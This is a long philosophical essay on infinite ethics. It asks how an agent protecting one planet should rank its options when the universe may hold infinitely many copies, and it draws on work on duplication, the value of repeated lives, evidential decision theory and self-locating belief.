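Schwitzgebel would deny that our acts affect only finitely many places. If effects spread into an endless series of future galaxies, saving this planet also produces infinitely many unpredictable gains and losses. The running difference in value between saving it and not saving it then behaves like the score in a coin-tossing game in which one player starts a point ahead. If the coin is fair, the lead changes infinitely often, so neither option stays ahead.

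An agent can still choose between the purchases by comparing chances place by place. As far as it can tell, a given planet in the remote future has the same chance of flourishing whichever purchase it makes, so the defence is better here and no worse anywhere else. Schwitzgebel rejects a similar argument, which treats the remote effects as equal on average and subtracts them from both sides, because ordinary subtraction leads to absurdities in infinite sums. That objection doesn't apply to an agent that compares one place at a time, because it never forms an infinite sum. But the agent has to treat its ignorance about each remote planet as an equal chance of flourishing under either purchase, and someone could reasonably object to that.

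Tarsney and Wilkinson also allow for acts with unpredictable infinite effects. They say the serious unsolved cases are improbable physical scenarios in which an act would have predictable infinite effects.

### How a large background changes a share

The share reading could be repaired in a similar way, by looking only at the difference the agent makes, but this would change what it recommends. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) study what happens to moral theories that rank outcomes by average welfare when there is a large *background population*, meaning people who will exist with the same welfare whatever we choose.

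Suppose the background contains N people with average welfare a, and an option adds n people with total welfare T. The new average is (Na + T)/(N + n), which equals a + (T − na)/(N + n). When N is enormous, the divisor is practically the same for every option, so the best option has the highest T − na. Each added person counts for the amount by which their welfare exceeds the background average. Philosophers call this *critical-level utilitarianism*, and the critical level here is a.

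A large background population can reverse a choice based on average welfare. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise all of them to 2 or create n new people with welfare 1.5. With no background population, the first option is better because its average is 2, while the second option's average is below 1.5 for any n. With an immense background population whose average is 0, the option with the higher total welfare is better. The first option's total is 20 billion and the second's is 10 billion + 1.5n, so the second is better if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people.

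They argue that real backgrounds are large. Even counting only mammals since the dinosaurs died out, they estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 beings with welfare have lived on Earth. If the universe contains infinitely many such beings, they suggest using the formula T − na to compare outcomes that differ in only finitely many lives. They add that this requires defining the average of an infinite background, for example by counting over growing regions.

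The same formula applies to the three options for the ship's equipment: keep most of it here (X), divide it equally with the second planet (Y), or divide it and create a third planet with a 0.5 chance of staying habitable (Z). The expected numbers of habitable planets were 1.5, 1.56 and 2.06, and Y was best on the share reading. If there are infinitely many other copies and a proportion s of them stay habitable, the scores become 1.5 − 2s for X, 1.56 − 2s for Y and 2.06 − 3s for Z.

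If s is 0.7, the scores are 0.10, 0.16 and −0.04, and Y is still best. If s is 0.3, they are 0.90, 0.96 and 1.16, and Z is best, because the third planet would do better than the typical copy. An agent that repairs its goal this way would have to know how distant planets fare before it could decide whether to create one nearby. When every option leaves the same number of planets, s doesn't affect the ranking, and the repaired share reading ranks the options the same way as a total over the planets the agent can affect.

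### Where "around here" would end

Knutzen's proposal to promote value "around here" avoids these calculations, if the restriction can be justified. David Lewis faced a more extreme version of the same problem because he held that every possible world is as real as ours, so reality as a whole contains every possible good and evil whatever anyone does. According to Knobe and colleagues, Lewis suggested in 1986 that we give up on a universalistic ethics and show particular concern for the people in our own world. Knutzen notes that Lewis called this an "ethics of our world" and draws a similar lesson from an infinite universe.

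But Lewis had a natural boundary, because nothing in another possible world is at any distance from us or causally connected to us. As Knobe and colleagues emphasise, distant regions of an infinite universe lie in the same spacetime as Earth and share a causal origin with it. A boundary between Earth and those regions needs some other justification.

One candidate for the boundary is the *affectable universe*, the part that we could influence under the known laws of physics. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, compared with about 400 billion that we can observe, and that the whole universe is at least 154 times larger than the affectable part. *On infinite ethics* gives the speed of light and the growth of entropy as reasons to think that our influence is finite. This boundary would not be arbitrary, because it depends on physics rather than on our sympathies.

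Tarsney and Thomas nevertheless object to counting only what lies in the agent's causal future, a rule Bostrom called a *causal domain restriction*. They find it hard to see why an act should get credit for improving that region if it makes the world as a whole worse. They also show that agents who share this rule can work against each other if they care about averages. In their example, agent A first creates either one person with welfare 0, who will die before agent B chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will live after B does. B then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

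If A creates the person with welfare 0, B doesn't count that person, who is in B's past. B therefore prefers one person at 6 to three at 5, and A, who counts everybody, gets an average of 3. If A creates the person at −1, B has to count that person. B then prefers the three at 5, because the average is 3.5 with them and 2.5 with the single person at 6. A's average is also 3.5, which is higher than 3, so A creates the person at −1. But both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for A and 5 for B.

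Neither objection applies to an agent that adds up value instead of averaging it. Whatever the agent can't affect is the same under every option and cancels out, so no act can improve the part it can affect while making the rest worse. The restriction to what it can affect therefore follows from the comparison over growing regions and needs no separate principle. The agent can care equally about every planet and still attend only to those it can help. If "around here" meant something smaller, such as this galaxy or this planet, the agent would need a further reason, like the father's attachment to his daughter.

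*Eternal futures and finite agency* objects that if past, present and future are equally real, we cannot meaningfully affect any of the future, so using the word "affectable" assumes what needs explaining. This seems mistaken to me, because what happens on Earth in a thousand years can depend on what the agent buys today even if both are equally real, just as the last page of a finished novel depends on the earlier ones.

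The boundary in time is less certain. If Schwitzgebel is right that our effects never die out, the affectable universe contains infinitely many later galaxies, and restricting the goal to what the agent can affect no longer makes the sums finite. He suggests that we could discount consequences by their distance in space and time or limit the range we consider, but accepts Bostrom's argument that no such rule will be entirely elegant or intuitive. Restricting the goal to what the agent can *predictably* affect works better, although the boundary then depends on what the agent knows and moves outwards as it learns more.

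In the near future, the affectable universe almost certainly contains no other exact copy of Earth, because 20 billion galaxies are far too few for a match. If an agent counted only planets in this region, all four readings would favour the defence, as they did when it believed in a single Earth. The readings would differ again if people learned to build a planet like the third one in option Z, because that planet would lie inside the region and the agent would have to decide whether a duplicate of Earth was worth making.

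## Whether an exact copy adds anything of value

The third planet in option Z would begin as an exact copy of Earth, and the total reading counts it as fully as a planet unlike any other. But an exact rerun of history might be worth less than the first run. Two identical minds might have only one experience between them, so that a copy adds nothing to count. Or there might be two experiences, with the second worth less because the first already exists.

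### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains that match down to the individual atoms have one experience or two. *Duplication* is the view that they have two experiences that are exactly alike. *Unification* is the view that they have one, which both brains support. Bostrom leaves aside how many persons there are, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two persons might share one. He denies that the choice between these views is only about words, because it affects what we should do and believe.

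Bostrom's ethical argument starts with someone who could copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy would add no pain, so pleasure and pain give no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere. In an infinite universe, chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did, so on Unification nobody could cause any pain or pleasure. A dentist who forgot the anaesthetic, for example, would not add to the pain in the universe. Bostrom thinks we should surely reject this, and therefore accept Duplication.

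The argument uses a moral conviction to settle how many experiences exist. A defender of Unification could try to keep the conviction in another way, for instance by holding that the dentist wronged this patient even if the total amount of pain did not increase. Bostrom expects any such repair to be less natural than Duplication. That seems right, because the patient was not in pain before and is now. The example also counts against the view that there are two pains but that any after the first has no weight, since that view also implies that the dentist made nothing worse.

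Bostrom's other main argument is that Unification would stop readings like ours from being evidence in an infinite universe. The background radiation is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in an infinite universe some observers will mistakenly read 3.1 degrees. Our reading is still evidence, because 2.7 would be a common reading if the true temperature were 2.7 and a rare one if it were 3.1. On Unification, there would be exactly one experience of each fully specific kind, so neither reading would be more common. Even if there were more possible ways of experiencing one reading than the other, that ratio would be the same whatever the temperature was. Someone could answer by counting brains instead of experiences, but then the number of identical brains would matter after all, at least as evidence.

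Bostrom also appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, he writes, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a brain that shares an experience with another brain still supports that experience. Your experience need not stop at 10:34. The only change is that the same experience would then exist in the universe even without your brain.

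Zuboff (1990) defends Unification with a story about two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same stimulation. A researcher swaps a quarter of one brain with the corresponding quarter of the other, and continues until the brains have exchanged all their matter. As Bostrom reconstructs the argument, there is no moment at which you cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there is one experience at each end of the table throughout, so there are two experiences whether we say that the brains changed places or that they swapped their matter.

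To count copies, we also need to know when one experience becomes two. Assuming that a computer could have experiences, Bostrom imagines splitting every wire of such a computer lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, and moving apart halves that are already insulated changes only the distance between them. He concludes that the second experience begins when the halves are insulated from each other, because each could then respond separately to a different input. By this test, distant copies of Earth clearly count as separate.

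If Bostrom is right, a copy of Earth with people on it would contain further experiences. It doesn't follow that they are worth as much as the first ones.

### A hundred identical simulations

In Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a powerful being named Omega tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation. There are 100 identical copies of it across the real universe. They do not communicate, but they all run the same deterministic program from the same starting data and will almost certainly stay in step until the universe ends. The organisation that maintains them has nearly run out of money and has two options:

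- A: "Shut down all but one copy of the simulation." That copy runs until the universe ends, and the other 99 turn to dust at once.
- B: "Enter into a fair gamble at 99:1 odds with their remaining money." A win would pay for all the servers, and a loss would mean the end of every copy.

The organisation follows a version of utilitarianism and is indifferent, so Omega lets you choose. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would.

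Option B has a 1 per cent chance of keeping 100 simulations, so the expected number of survivors is 1 under both options. Each simulation also has a 1 per cent chance of surviving under either option, if each is equally likely to be the one that A spares. The options differ only in the chance that at least one simulation survives, which is certain under A and 1 per cent under B. An agent is therefore indifferent between them on the here, total and share readings of its goal, and prefers A on the some-copy reading. Dai calls the intuition behind his choice "identical copy immortality". He thinks that extra identical copies of him add little, and that destroying some of them does little harm as long as one survives.

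Several commenters offered other explanations of the preference for A. One attributed it to risk aversion, which also makes people prefer a certain $100 to a 1 per cent chance of $10,000. Another replied that people are cautious with money because each extra $100 is worth less to them, so similar caution about simulations would already assume that later copies are worth less. A third thought the preference was selfish and that an impartial utilitarian would be indifferent. But a person who cares only about their own survival, and does not regard a copy as themselves, has a 1 per cent chance of surviving under either option and so has no reason to prefer A.

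The most serious objection comes from a commenter who supposes that somebody richer is running 50 more copies, which are certain to continue. Indifference between A and B then looks more reasonable. To check that this indifference doesn't extend to everything, the commenter introduces an option C, in which the organisation switches off all its servers and spends the money on enjoying itself. The commenter still prefers both A and B to C, and concludes that indifference between A and B is counterintuitive but not wrong.

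The 50 assured copies matter because an infinite universe always contains such copies. If extra copies are worth nothing once one is safe, then in such a universe A, B and C are equally good, and saving this planet is no better than letting it become barren. One reply in the discussion limits the intuition to copies relatively near each other. But Dai's simulations never affect one another, so it is hard to see why a nearby copy should make up for a loss when a distant one does not. Dai says that the intuition does not extend fully to copies in other quantum branches or other possible worlds, and that we seem to have no theory of why.

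#### Variety

Perhaps people value variety. In an example from *Population ethics and the value of variety*, ten equally happy people who are all different seem better than ten who are all alike. Similarly, a hundred identical universes seem hardly better than one, but a hundred interestingly different ones sound much more appealing. Some replies to a follow-up poll, *What value extra copies*, fit this pattern. One person places no value on copies that never diverge, and another would love to have copies who did other things, to find out whether they could have been a good composer.

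Forethought's *The Saturation View* turns this preference into a theory of which populations are better. The theory responds to a problem the essay calls the Monoculture Recommendation, which is that many existing theories imply the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to make replicas of a small number of beings. On the Saturation View, the value of a life depends partly on how many relevantly similar lives already exist. Each further near-duplicate adds less, and their total value approaches a bound. When lives are few or diverse, the view agrees with simply adding up welfare.

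Applying this kind of discount to copies of Earth raises two difficulties. First, if lives beyond our reach count among those that already exist, every type of life in an infinite universe has already reached its maximum total value, and nothing we do for anyone adds value. The second difficulty concerns suffering. If repeated pains also count for less, the problem in Bostrom's example of the copied brain returns in a weaker form. If we discount only the joys, repeating a good life can make the total bad. Suppose that each copy of a life contains ten units of joy and one of pain, that the joys of all the copies together are worth at most 100, and that the pains add up in full. The first life is clearly worth having, but more than a hundred copies would be worse than none.

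A commenter on Dai's post suggests counting a second person according to how much they differ from the first. A slight difference adds only slightly to the count, and any difference past a cut-off adds a full person. Without the cut-off, extreme eccentrics would count for more than everyone else. The third planet in option Z would match Earth only on its first morning, so under this proposal it would soon count almost in full.

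### Four ways to value a repeated cosmos

Schwitzgebel asks the same question about whole universes. In the first, there is a big bang, things exist for a while, everything collapses, and nothing follows. In the second, the whole sequence happens exactly twice, and in the third it repeats forever. (He gives each cycle a unique tag, so that nobody can object that the cycles are really one.) If the first universe has value x, there are four simple views about the others:

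- *Equal Value*: all three universes are worth x. Repetition neither adds nor removes anything.
- *Linear Value*: two cycles are worth 2x, and endless cycles have infinite value.
- *Diminishing Returns*: two cycles are worth more than x but less than 2x. The value of endless cycles may be finite or infinite.
- *Loss of Value*: two cycles are worth less than x, and endless repetition is worse still, perhaps infinitely bad.

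Linear Value corresponds to the total reading and Equal Value to the some-copy reading. To compare what the other views imply about the ship's equipment, we can treat thriving planets as repetitions of one another, though in fact they would diverge. Suppose a second thriving planet adds r times as much value as the first. The chance that both planets thrive is 0.54 if the agent keeps most of the equipment here (X) and about 0.608 if it divides the equipment (Y). X therefore scores 0.96 + 0.54r and Y scores about 0.952 + 0.608r, so Y is better whenever r exceeds about 0.12, which allows for a steep discount on the second planet.

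Z, which also creates the third planet, beats both X and Y whenever further thriving planets add value or do no harm. With r = 0.5 and a third planet worth half as much as the second, the scores are 1.23 for X, 1.26 for Y and 1.44 for Z. Loss of Value reverses the order. If each thriving planet after the first takes away 0.2, the scores are 0.85, 0.83 and 0.76. A strong reason to reject this view is that it implies an agent who was sure this planet would thrive should hope that the other became barren.

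Schwitzgebel argues against Equal Value and Loss of Value by imagining a goldfish with a thirty-second memory. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, enjoying the same reeds, stones and other fish as if they were new each time. Every circuit is exactly alike. If we explained this to the goldfish, it would not conclude that another circuit was pointless. Stopping the fish would harm it, however many circuits it had completed, because each experience is good when it happens.

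Schwitzgebel grants that the first time may be special, and that later repetitions may make it slightly less so. Two copies of the *Mona Lisa* would each be worth less than one is now, although he wonders whether that only reflects our habit of pricing scarce things. As long as later repetitions add more value than they take away, Diminishing Returns is correct. If the amount each one adds also does not shrink towards zero, endless repetition has infinite value. The total can be infinite even if the additions do shrink to zero, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but it can also be finite, since 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2.

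The goldfish example refutes the idea that an experience loses its value for whoever has it because the same thing has happened before. But the example involves a single goldfish that wants to carry on. If a universe ended after one cycle, no creature would be waiting to begin the second, and Schwitzgebel himself denies that a later duplicate of you would be you. A closer comparison would be deciding whether to put an identical fish in an empty second pool. Someone might think it terrible to stop the first fish and still see no reason to add another.

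Schwitzgebel helps to fill this gap by asking what we should hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never interact with. He expects most people to prefer a planet with complex life, love and philosophy to a sterile rock, and to think it a loss if something prevented that life from starting. If so, creating good lives is worthwhile, and the goldfish example gives a reason to think that repetition does not cancel their worth. A defender of Equal Value could still reply that the distant planet matters because its poems are different from ours. The case for saving a copy that already exists is therefore stronger than the case for making one.

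### Existing people and new people

Yudkowsky (2008), in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, reached a similar preference from cosmology. He starts from a Big World, a universe large enough relative to the range of possibilities that every possible person exists somewhere. If we decide not to create someone here, that person is still born in other regions, so we have not deprived anybody of existence. He concludes that we should worry less about creating many people and more about the welfare of people who already live in our region. Killing people to replace them with happier ones would not help, because it would only shorten the same people's lives on average. Yudkowsky says he is unsure that the argument makes sense.

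Yudkowsky's numerical example begins with 999 babies in happy regions for every one in an unhappy region. If the happy regions instead had ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, the universe would go from 99.9 per cent "really happy" to 99.99 per cent "sorta happy". Yudkowsky is inclined to reject the change. An agent that adds up welfare would be indifferent, because 999 lives at 1 and 9,990 lives at 0.1 have the same total, so his answer must rest on something other than a plain total. Average welfare would fall by about nine tenths, provided it was positive to begin with.

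In a large finite universe, as Tarsney and Thomas showed, caring about average welfare amounts to counting each new life by how far its welfare exceeds the average of everyone we cannot affect. If that average is 5, a new person with welfare 8 adds 3, as much as raising an existing person's welfare by 3. Simply adding up welfare would count the new person as 8. Averaging therefore favours existing people here, but only by the size of the background average. If that average were −5, the new person would add 13. In an infinite universe, nobody can change the average.

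Yudkowsky could instead average over each type of person separately and want the largest possible proportion of each person's copies to be happy, just as he wants the largest possible proportion of his own future selves to be happy. A commenter named Carl pointed out a strange result for an agent who could create minds at will. A few extra happy copies change the proportion most for rare types of people, so effort would do the most good there. People who exist here are probably of common types, so the agent would neglect them almost entirely, although the argument was meant to protect them.

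In his replies, Yudkowsky relies more on variety. He argues that the more people exist, the less diversity each new one adds, so making lives good becomes more important. On a single Earth, he says, mathematicians should share their results to avoid duplicating work, but in a universe of countless Earths they might avoid spoilers so they can enjoy finding the best theorems themselves. This argument gives a reason not to create people for the sake of diversity, but it doesn't give a reason to improve the lives of existing people, because their happier futures also exist somewhere. Another commenter asked how anything we do could matter if it matters only that each possible life exists at least once.

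Yudkowsky's remaining claim is that once someone is born in our region, their future is our region's responsibility. This claim requires neither an average nor a Big World, and it resembles the father's concern for his daughter. The Big World removes only one motive for creating people, the wish to spare them from never existing. Even that depends on treating a person as a type, because a child born elsewhere would be exactly like the one we did not have but would not be that child. The argument still has some force when we have no particular child in mind. It is therefore a reason to be less eager to create the third planet, but not a reason to value the people on the second one less, since they already exist.

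The trustees with the written charter would need an opinion on whether an exact copy adds value before they built a copy of Earth. An agent that wants to keep this particular planet habitable wouldn't need one, because the here reading favours X whether a thriving copy is worth as much as the original or nothing. The father doesn't need one either. Even if Unification were true, and his daughter shared a single pain with girls in other galaxies, he would still want her to stop feeling it.

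## Whether one agent's choice settles what its copies do

Knobe and colleagues imagine a novelist deciding whether to spend the evening working on his book or watching a sitcom. They place him in two different universes. In the first, everything he does repeats exactly, forever. In the second, space is infinite, and infinitely many exact copies of him face the same decision at the same moment.

If events recur exactly and he watches television instead of writing the chapter, he does so in every cycle. He wastes the evening infinitely many times, which is why Nietzsche called the thought of return "the greatest weight". In the infinite space, however, infinitely many of his copies write the chapter and infinitely many don't, whatever he does. Some of them do whatever he decides against, so his choice can seem not to matter.

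The first impression is partly misleading because recurrence multiplies the value of both options by the same number. If an evening of work is worth 3 to the novelist and an evening of television is worth 2, then over a thousand cycles they are worth 3,000 and 2,000. The stakes are higher, but work is still the better choice. The second impression leaves out how common each choice is among his copies. Some work and some watch television, but he doesn't know the proportions, and he might care about them.

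Knobe and colleagues discuss this in a footnote. The novelist has the same brain, memories and unfinished chapter as his copies, so most of them have probably made the same decision he makes. By working, he maximises the expected frequency with which they work. They call this a complex problem in decision theory and set it aside. They assume it would be a mistake for him to aim at that frequency, since he has no causal effect on his copies.

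They are taking a side in a long dispute. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent weighs each outcome by the probability that an act would cause it. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, whether or not the act causes it. The two theories usually favor the same act, but they differ here because the novelist's working is evidence that his copies work, though it does not cause them to.

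### From one half to two thirds

Suppose that an unknown proportion s of the copies choose to work, and that the novelist begins by treating every value of s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The expected value of s is then 1/2. He has no reason to think he is unusual among his copies, so if the proportion is s, the chance that he works is also s. When he finds that he has chosen to work, he should therefore weight each possible value of s by s itself. The new expected value, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

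∫ s² ds ÷ ∫ s ds = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3.

If he watches television, each possible share s of copies who work is weighted by 1 − s, and the expected share falls to 1/3. The chance that a majority of his copies work is 3/4 if he works and 1/4 if he does not. Knobe and colleagues call agreement with the majority "highly probable", which is a little strong for someone who starts with no opinion, since the chance of agreement is 3/4.

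The gap between 2/3 and 1/3 depends on how uncertain he was. In general it equals the variance of s divided by m(1 − m), where m is the expected value of s beforehand. Here that is 1/12 divided by 1/4, or 1/3. But exact copies have identical brains when they begin to deliberate, so unless chance events in the brain often tip a decision, nearly all will decide alike. He might then think it equally likely that 99 per cent of them work and that 1 per cent do. The expected proportion who work is then about 98 per cent if he works and 2 per cent if he does not.

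The agent with the planet can apply the same numbers to its choice between the seed store, which gives a planet an 85 per cent chance of staying habitable, and the asteroid defence, which gives it a 90 per cent chance. If a proportion s of its copies buy the defence and the rest buy the store, the proportion of planets that stay habitable is 0.85 + 0.05s. Suppose the agent wants to maximise this proportion. If it reasons causally, it treats s as unaffected by its own purchase, so the expected proportion is 0.875 either way and this goal gives it no reason to prefer one purchase. If it reasons evidentially, the expected proportion is about 0.883 if it buys the defence and 0.867 if it buys the store.

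This advantage of about 0.017 is a third of the 0.05 that the defence gives an agent concerned only with its own planet. If the agent expects almost all its copies to make the same choice, the advantage rises to nearly 0.05. Evidential reasoning therefore restores the guidance that the share reading lost in an infinite universe. It favours the same choice as before, because what is best for one isolated planet is best for every planet in the same position.

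Buying the defence brings a similar gain on the total reading if the agent counts habitable planets over growing regions. In a sphere containing a million copies, the purchase is evidence of about 16,700 more habitable planets. It adds nothing on the some-copy reading, where the score is already 1.

### If the laws already fix the proportion

Knutzen's claim of powerlessness seems to rule this out, since helping Ayumi does not change the ratio of your duplicates who help theirs. He understands making a difference as counterfactual dependence, so you affect the world's overall value only if that value would have been different had you acted otherwise. He is right if we evaluate this by changing only your act and its effects. An evidential reasoner can agree, because she acts on what her choice indicates about the ratio and does not claim to change it.

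However, Knutzen's example assumes that you already know the ratio. If you are certain that it is two thirds, its variance is zero, and helping Ayumi tells you nothing about your duplicates. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) makes a similar point with a story about a game played by post. A player has written down the cooperative move because other players who think like her will probably do the same. A postal worker, who has become almost perfect at predicting the players, then tells her that 18 of the other 19 will not cooperate, so her own move is no longer useful evidence about theirs. An agent who knew its copies' ratio this reliably would get no guidance on the share reading from either theory, but nobody is in that position.

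Knutzen could reply that the ratio is settled whether or not anyone knows it. On the account of Knobe and colleagues, the frequency of each choice equals its quantum-mechanical probability. But that probability depends on the physical state of the copies when they start to deliberate, including how they weigh reasons, as well as on the laws. The novelist's own deliberation is an instance of the same process. Douglas Hofstadter, whose work Oesterheld builds on, observes that schoolchildren work out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it. A child who gets 39 has learned what every other child who divides correctly will get, even though the answer was already fixed.

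A causal decision theorist would answer that the child has only learned something, and that choosing an act for what one would learn from it is a mistake. This is the central disagreement, and the fixed ratio doesn't settle it. In *Newcomb's problem*, the best-known test case, a predictor has either filled a box or left it empty before the agent chooses, and philosophers still disagree about what the agent should do. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of philosophers sided with causal decision theory on this problem and about 20 per cent with its opponents.

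### Acting for agents elsewhere

The postal worker's players are in a game adapted from Hofstadter. Without talking to each other, twenty people each choose either to cooperate, which adds $2 to everybody else's payment, or to defect, which adds $5 to their own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. Yet if all twenty defect they get $5 each, and if all cooperate they get $38 each. A player who reasons evidentially and starts with no idea how many others will cooperate should expect about $25.33 from cooperating (two thirds of $38) and $17.67 from defecting (a third of $38, plus $5). If the players are exact copies who decide deterministically, they are certain to choose alike, so each gets $38 by cooperating or $5 by defecting.

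Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that most of its inhabitants can never interact, though some care about what happens in distant places. In his example, one agent wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can advance her own goal by 1 unit, or build a flourishing society that advances the goals of other agents elsewhere by 100. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art and interesting things lives among plenty of both, and could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little. If they think alike, each agent's generosity is evidence that the other will be generous too. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which hosts the paper, now calls the idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. CLR's *Overview* lists later papers on it but notes that it isn't currently one of the centre's research priorities.

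Most distant agents are not our copies, so Oesterheld has to rely on weak correlations. If a billion agents are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate when we do, we can expect 10 million more to cooperate. This argument works only for an agent that counts the total. On the share reading, a one-point shift is the same size however many agents there are, so how closely an agent's choice matches its copies' choices matters more than how many copies it has.

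In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that altruists who doubt evidential decision theory should usually follow it anyway. Their version of Newcomb's problem involves doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time predicted that you would take B alone, and otherwise it is empty. On evidential reasoning, you expect 9.9 doses from taking B alone and 1.1 from taking both, a difference of 8.8. On causal reasoning, taking both is better by one dose.

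Suppose you think there is only a 1 per cent chance that the evidential theory is right. Weighted by your confidence in each theory, taking one box gains 0.088 doses on the evidential theory and taking both gains 0.99 on the causal theory, so you should take both. But if distant people face the same problem, your taking one box is also evidence that they will save more lives. The evidential stakes need to be 11.25 times as large to change the decision. If each of those people is one percentage point more likely to take one box when you do, 1,025 of them are enough. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many exact copies of you, and the evidential stakes would grow without limit as you counted larger and larger regions.

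The share reading requires a much smaller concession. On this reading, if it is certain that there are infinitely many copies, the causal theory is indifferent between the store and the defence, so any confidence at all in the evidential theory is enough to favour the defence. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar case in which box A is certainly empty, so only the evidential theory gives a reason to care which boxes one takes.

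This requires the agent to weigh decision theories against each other, and a rule for doing so is itself a decision theory that the agent might doubt. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this regress is a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. They support the weighing with a thought experiment in which someone about to choose between the boxes can pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. Refusing seems reckless, but each theory on its own implies that buying the book wastes $5.

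### When a correlation should not count

The standard objection to evidential reasoning uses cases where an act and a misfortune have a common cause. In an example that Oesterheld takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, most people who chew gum have a gene that makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die of an abscess. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but an agent who learns that chewing is a sign of the gene seems to have evidential grounds not to chew.

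Oesterheld answers that the gene works by causing a desire for gum. Someone who gives up gum because he read the study learns nothing from that choice about whether he has the gene. Copies are different because they have read the same study and reason about it in the same way.

But the answer also limits what copies can learn from each other. If the novelist notices a strong wish to work before he has decided, the wish is evidence about his copies, who had it at the same moment. By deciding to work, he then learns only what the wish left uncertain. So the relevant gap is the one that remains near the end of his deliberation, and it could be well below 1/3.

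Some distant agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who gives to an "anti-charity" whenever you give to a charity, which halves the evidential stakes. They think that agents like us will probably outnumber our opposites, unless we have some reason to think ourselves special. Oesterheld adds that large groups cannot consist mainly of opposites, because in a choice between two options, if A always differs from B and B always differs from C, then A and C agree. Exact copies cannot tend to do the opposite of what we do, because the gap in the expected proportion is a variance divided by a positive number, and a variance cannot be negative.

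In the infinite case, the result also depends on where people are, because MacAskill and colleagues compare totals over growing regions. They show that rearranging the same people, without changing their welfare, can reverse the ranking of the two options. They accept this because they think a great many infinite universes could not be compared at all otherwise.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The novelist knows that he is on a planet where a novelist must choose, and every copy is in the same position. An agent might instead be unsure which of two very different positions it is in. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) imagines that Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The message says that the Force has made a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica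 of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so he is reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give equal probability to being Dr. Evil and being Dup, and should therefore surrender. His argument for equal odds concerns a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads and also make a duplicate of him, whatever the result. On waking, Al might be himself or the duplicate, and the coin might have landed either way. Elga argues that Al's probability for heads should be 10 per cent in each of these cases:

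- when he has no further information;
- if he learns that he is Al;
- if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second and third conditions respectively make "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" nine times as probable as "Al and heads". The two tails cases are therefore equally probable, at 45 per cent each. The first condition leaves 5 per cent for each heads case, so Al is as likely to be the duplicate as to be himself.

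To defend the third condition, Elga supposes that the researchers let only one of the two wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. He argues that someone would wake with these memories however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin. But anyone who thinks Al is entitled to be more confident that he is the original would say that waking is evidence for heads, so the argument may assume its conclusion. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more generally that principles of this sort usually confuse risk with uncertainty, treating having no idea which of two things is true as knowing that the odds are even, and that they tend to produce incoherent results in paradoxical cases.

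In an infinite universe, probability also cannot be divided equally among all the copies. Knobe and colleagues therefore treat an observer as chosen at random from a finite region and let the region grow. This gives a probability of being a certain kind of copy, such as one whose planet is about to be hit by an asteroid, but not of being one particular copy.

Dr. Evil can decide to surrender without relying on evidential decision theory. He cares about himself, he thinks there is an even chance that he is the one facing torture, and his own surrender would cause the Force to spare him. The other man will probably make the same choice, but that doesn't affect this reasoning, because neither can change what happens to the other. Elga is uneasy about where this leads, since Dr. Evil could have protected himself beforehand by stocking the battlestation with hundreds of brains in his exact state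 of mind, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could have responded by creating thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil by creating millions more.

The agent with the planet could face a similar problem if most planets where agents have the same evidence had formed by chance, without a sun. A seed store meant to last a thousand years would then be useless on most of them, and shelters against the cold would probably be the better choice, even for an agent that cared only about its own planet.

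### Two planets that can reach each other

On the here reading, correlation between isolated planets makes no difference. The defence gives this planet a 90 per cent chance, and learning that most copies bought it too doesn't change that. Oesterheld's argument for cooperation doesn't apply either, because it requires agents who care about what happens in our part of the universe, and an exact copy with a here goal cares only about its own planet. MacAskill and colleagues likewise restrict their argument to altruists.

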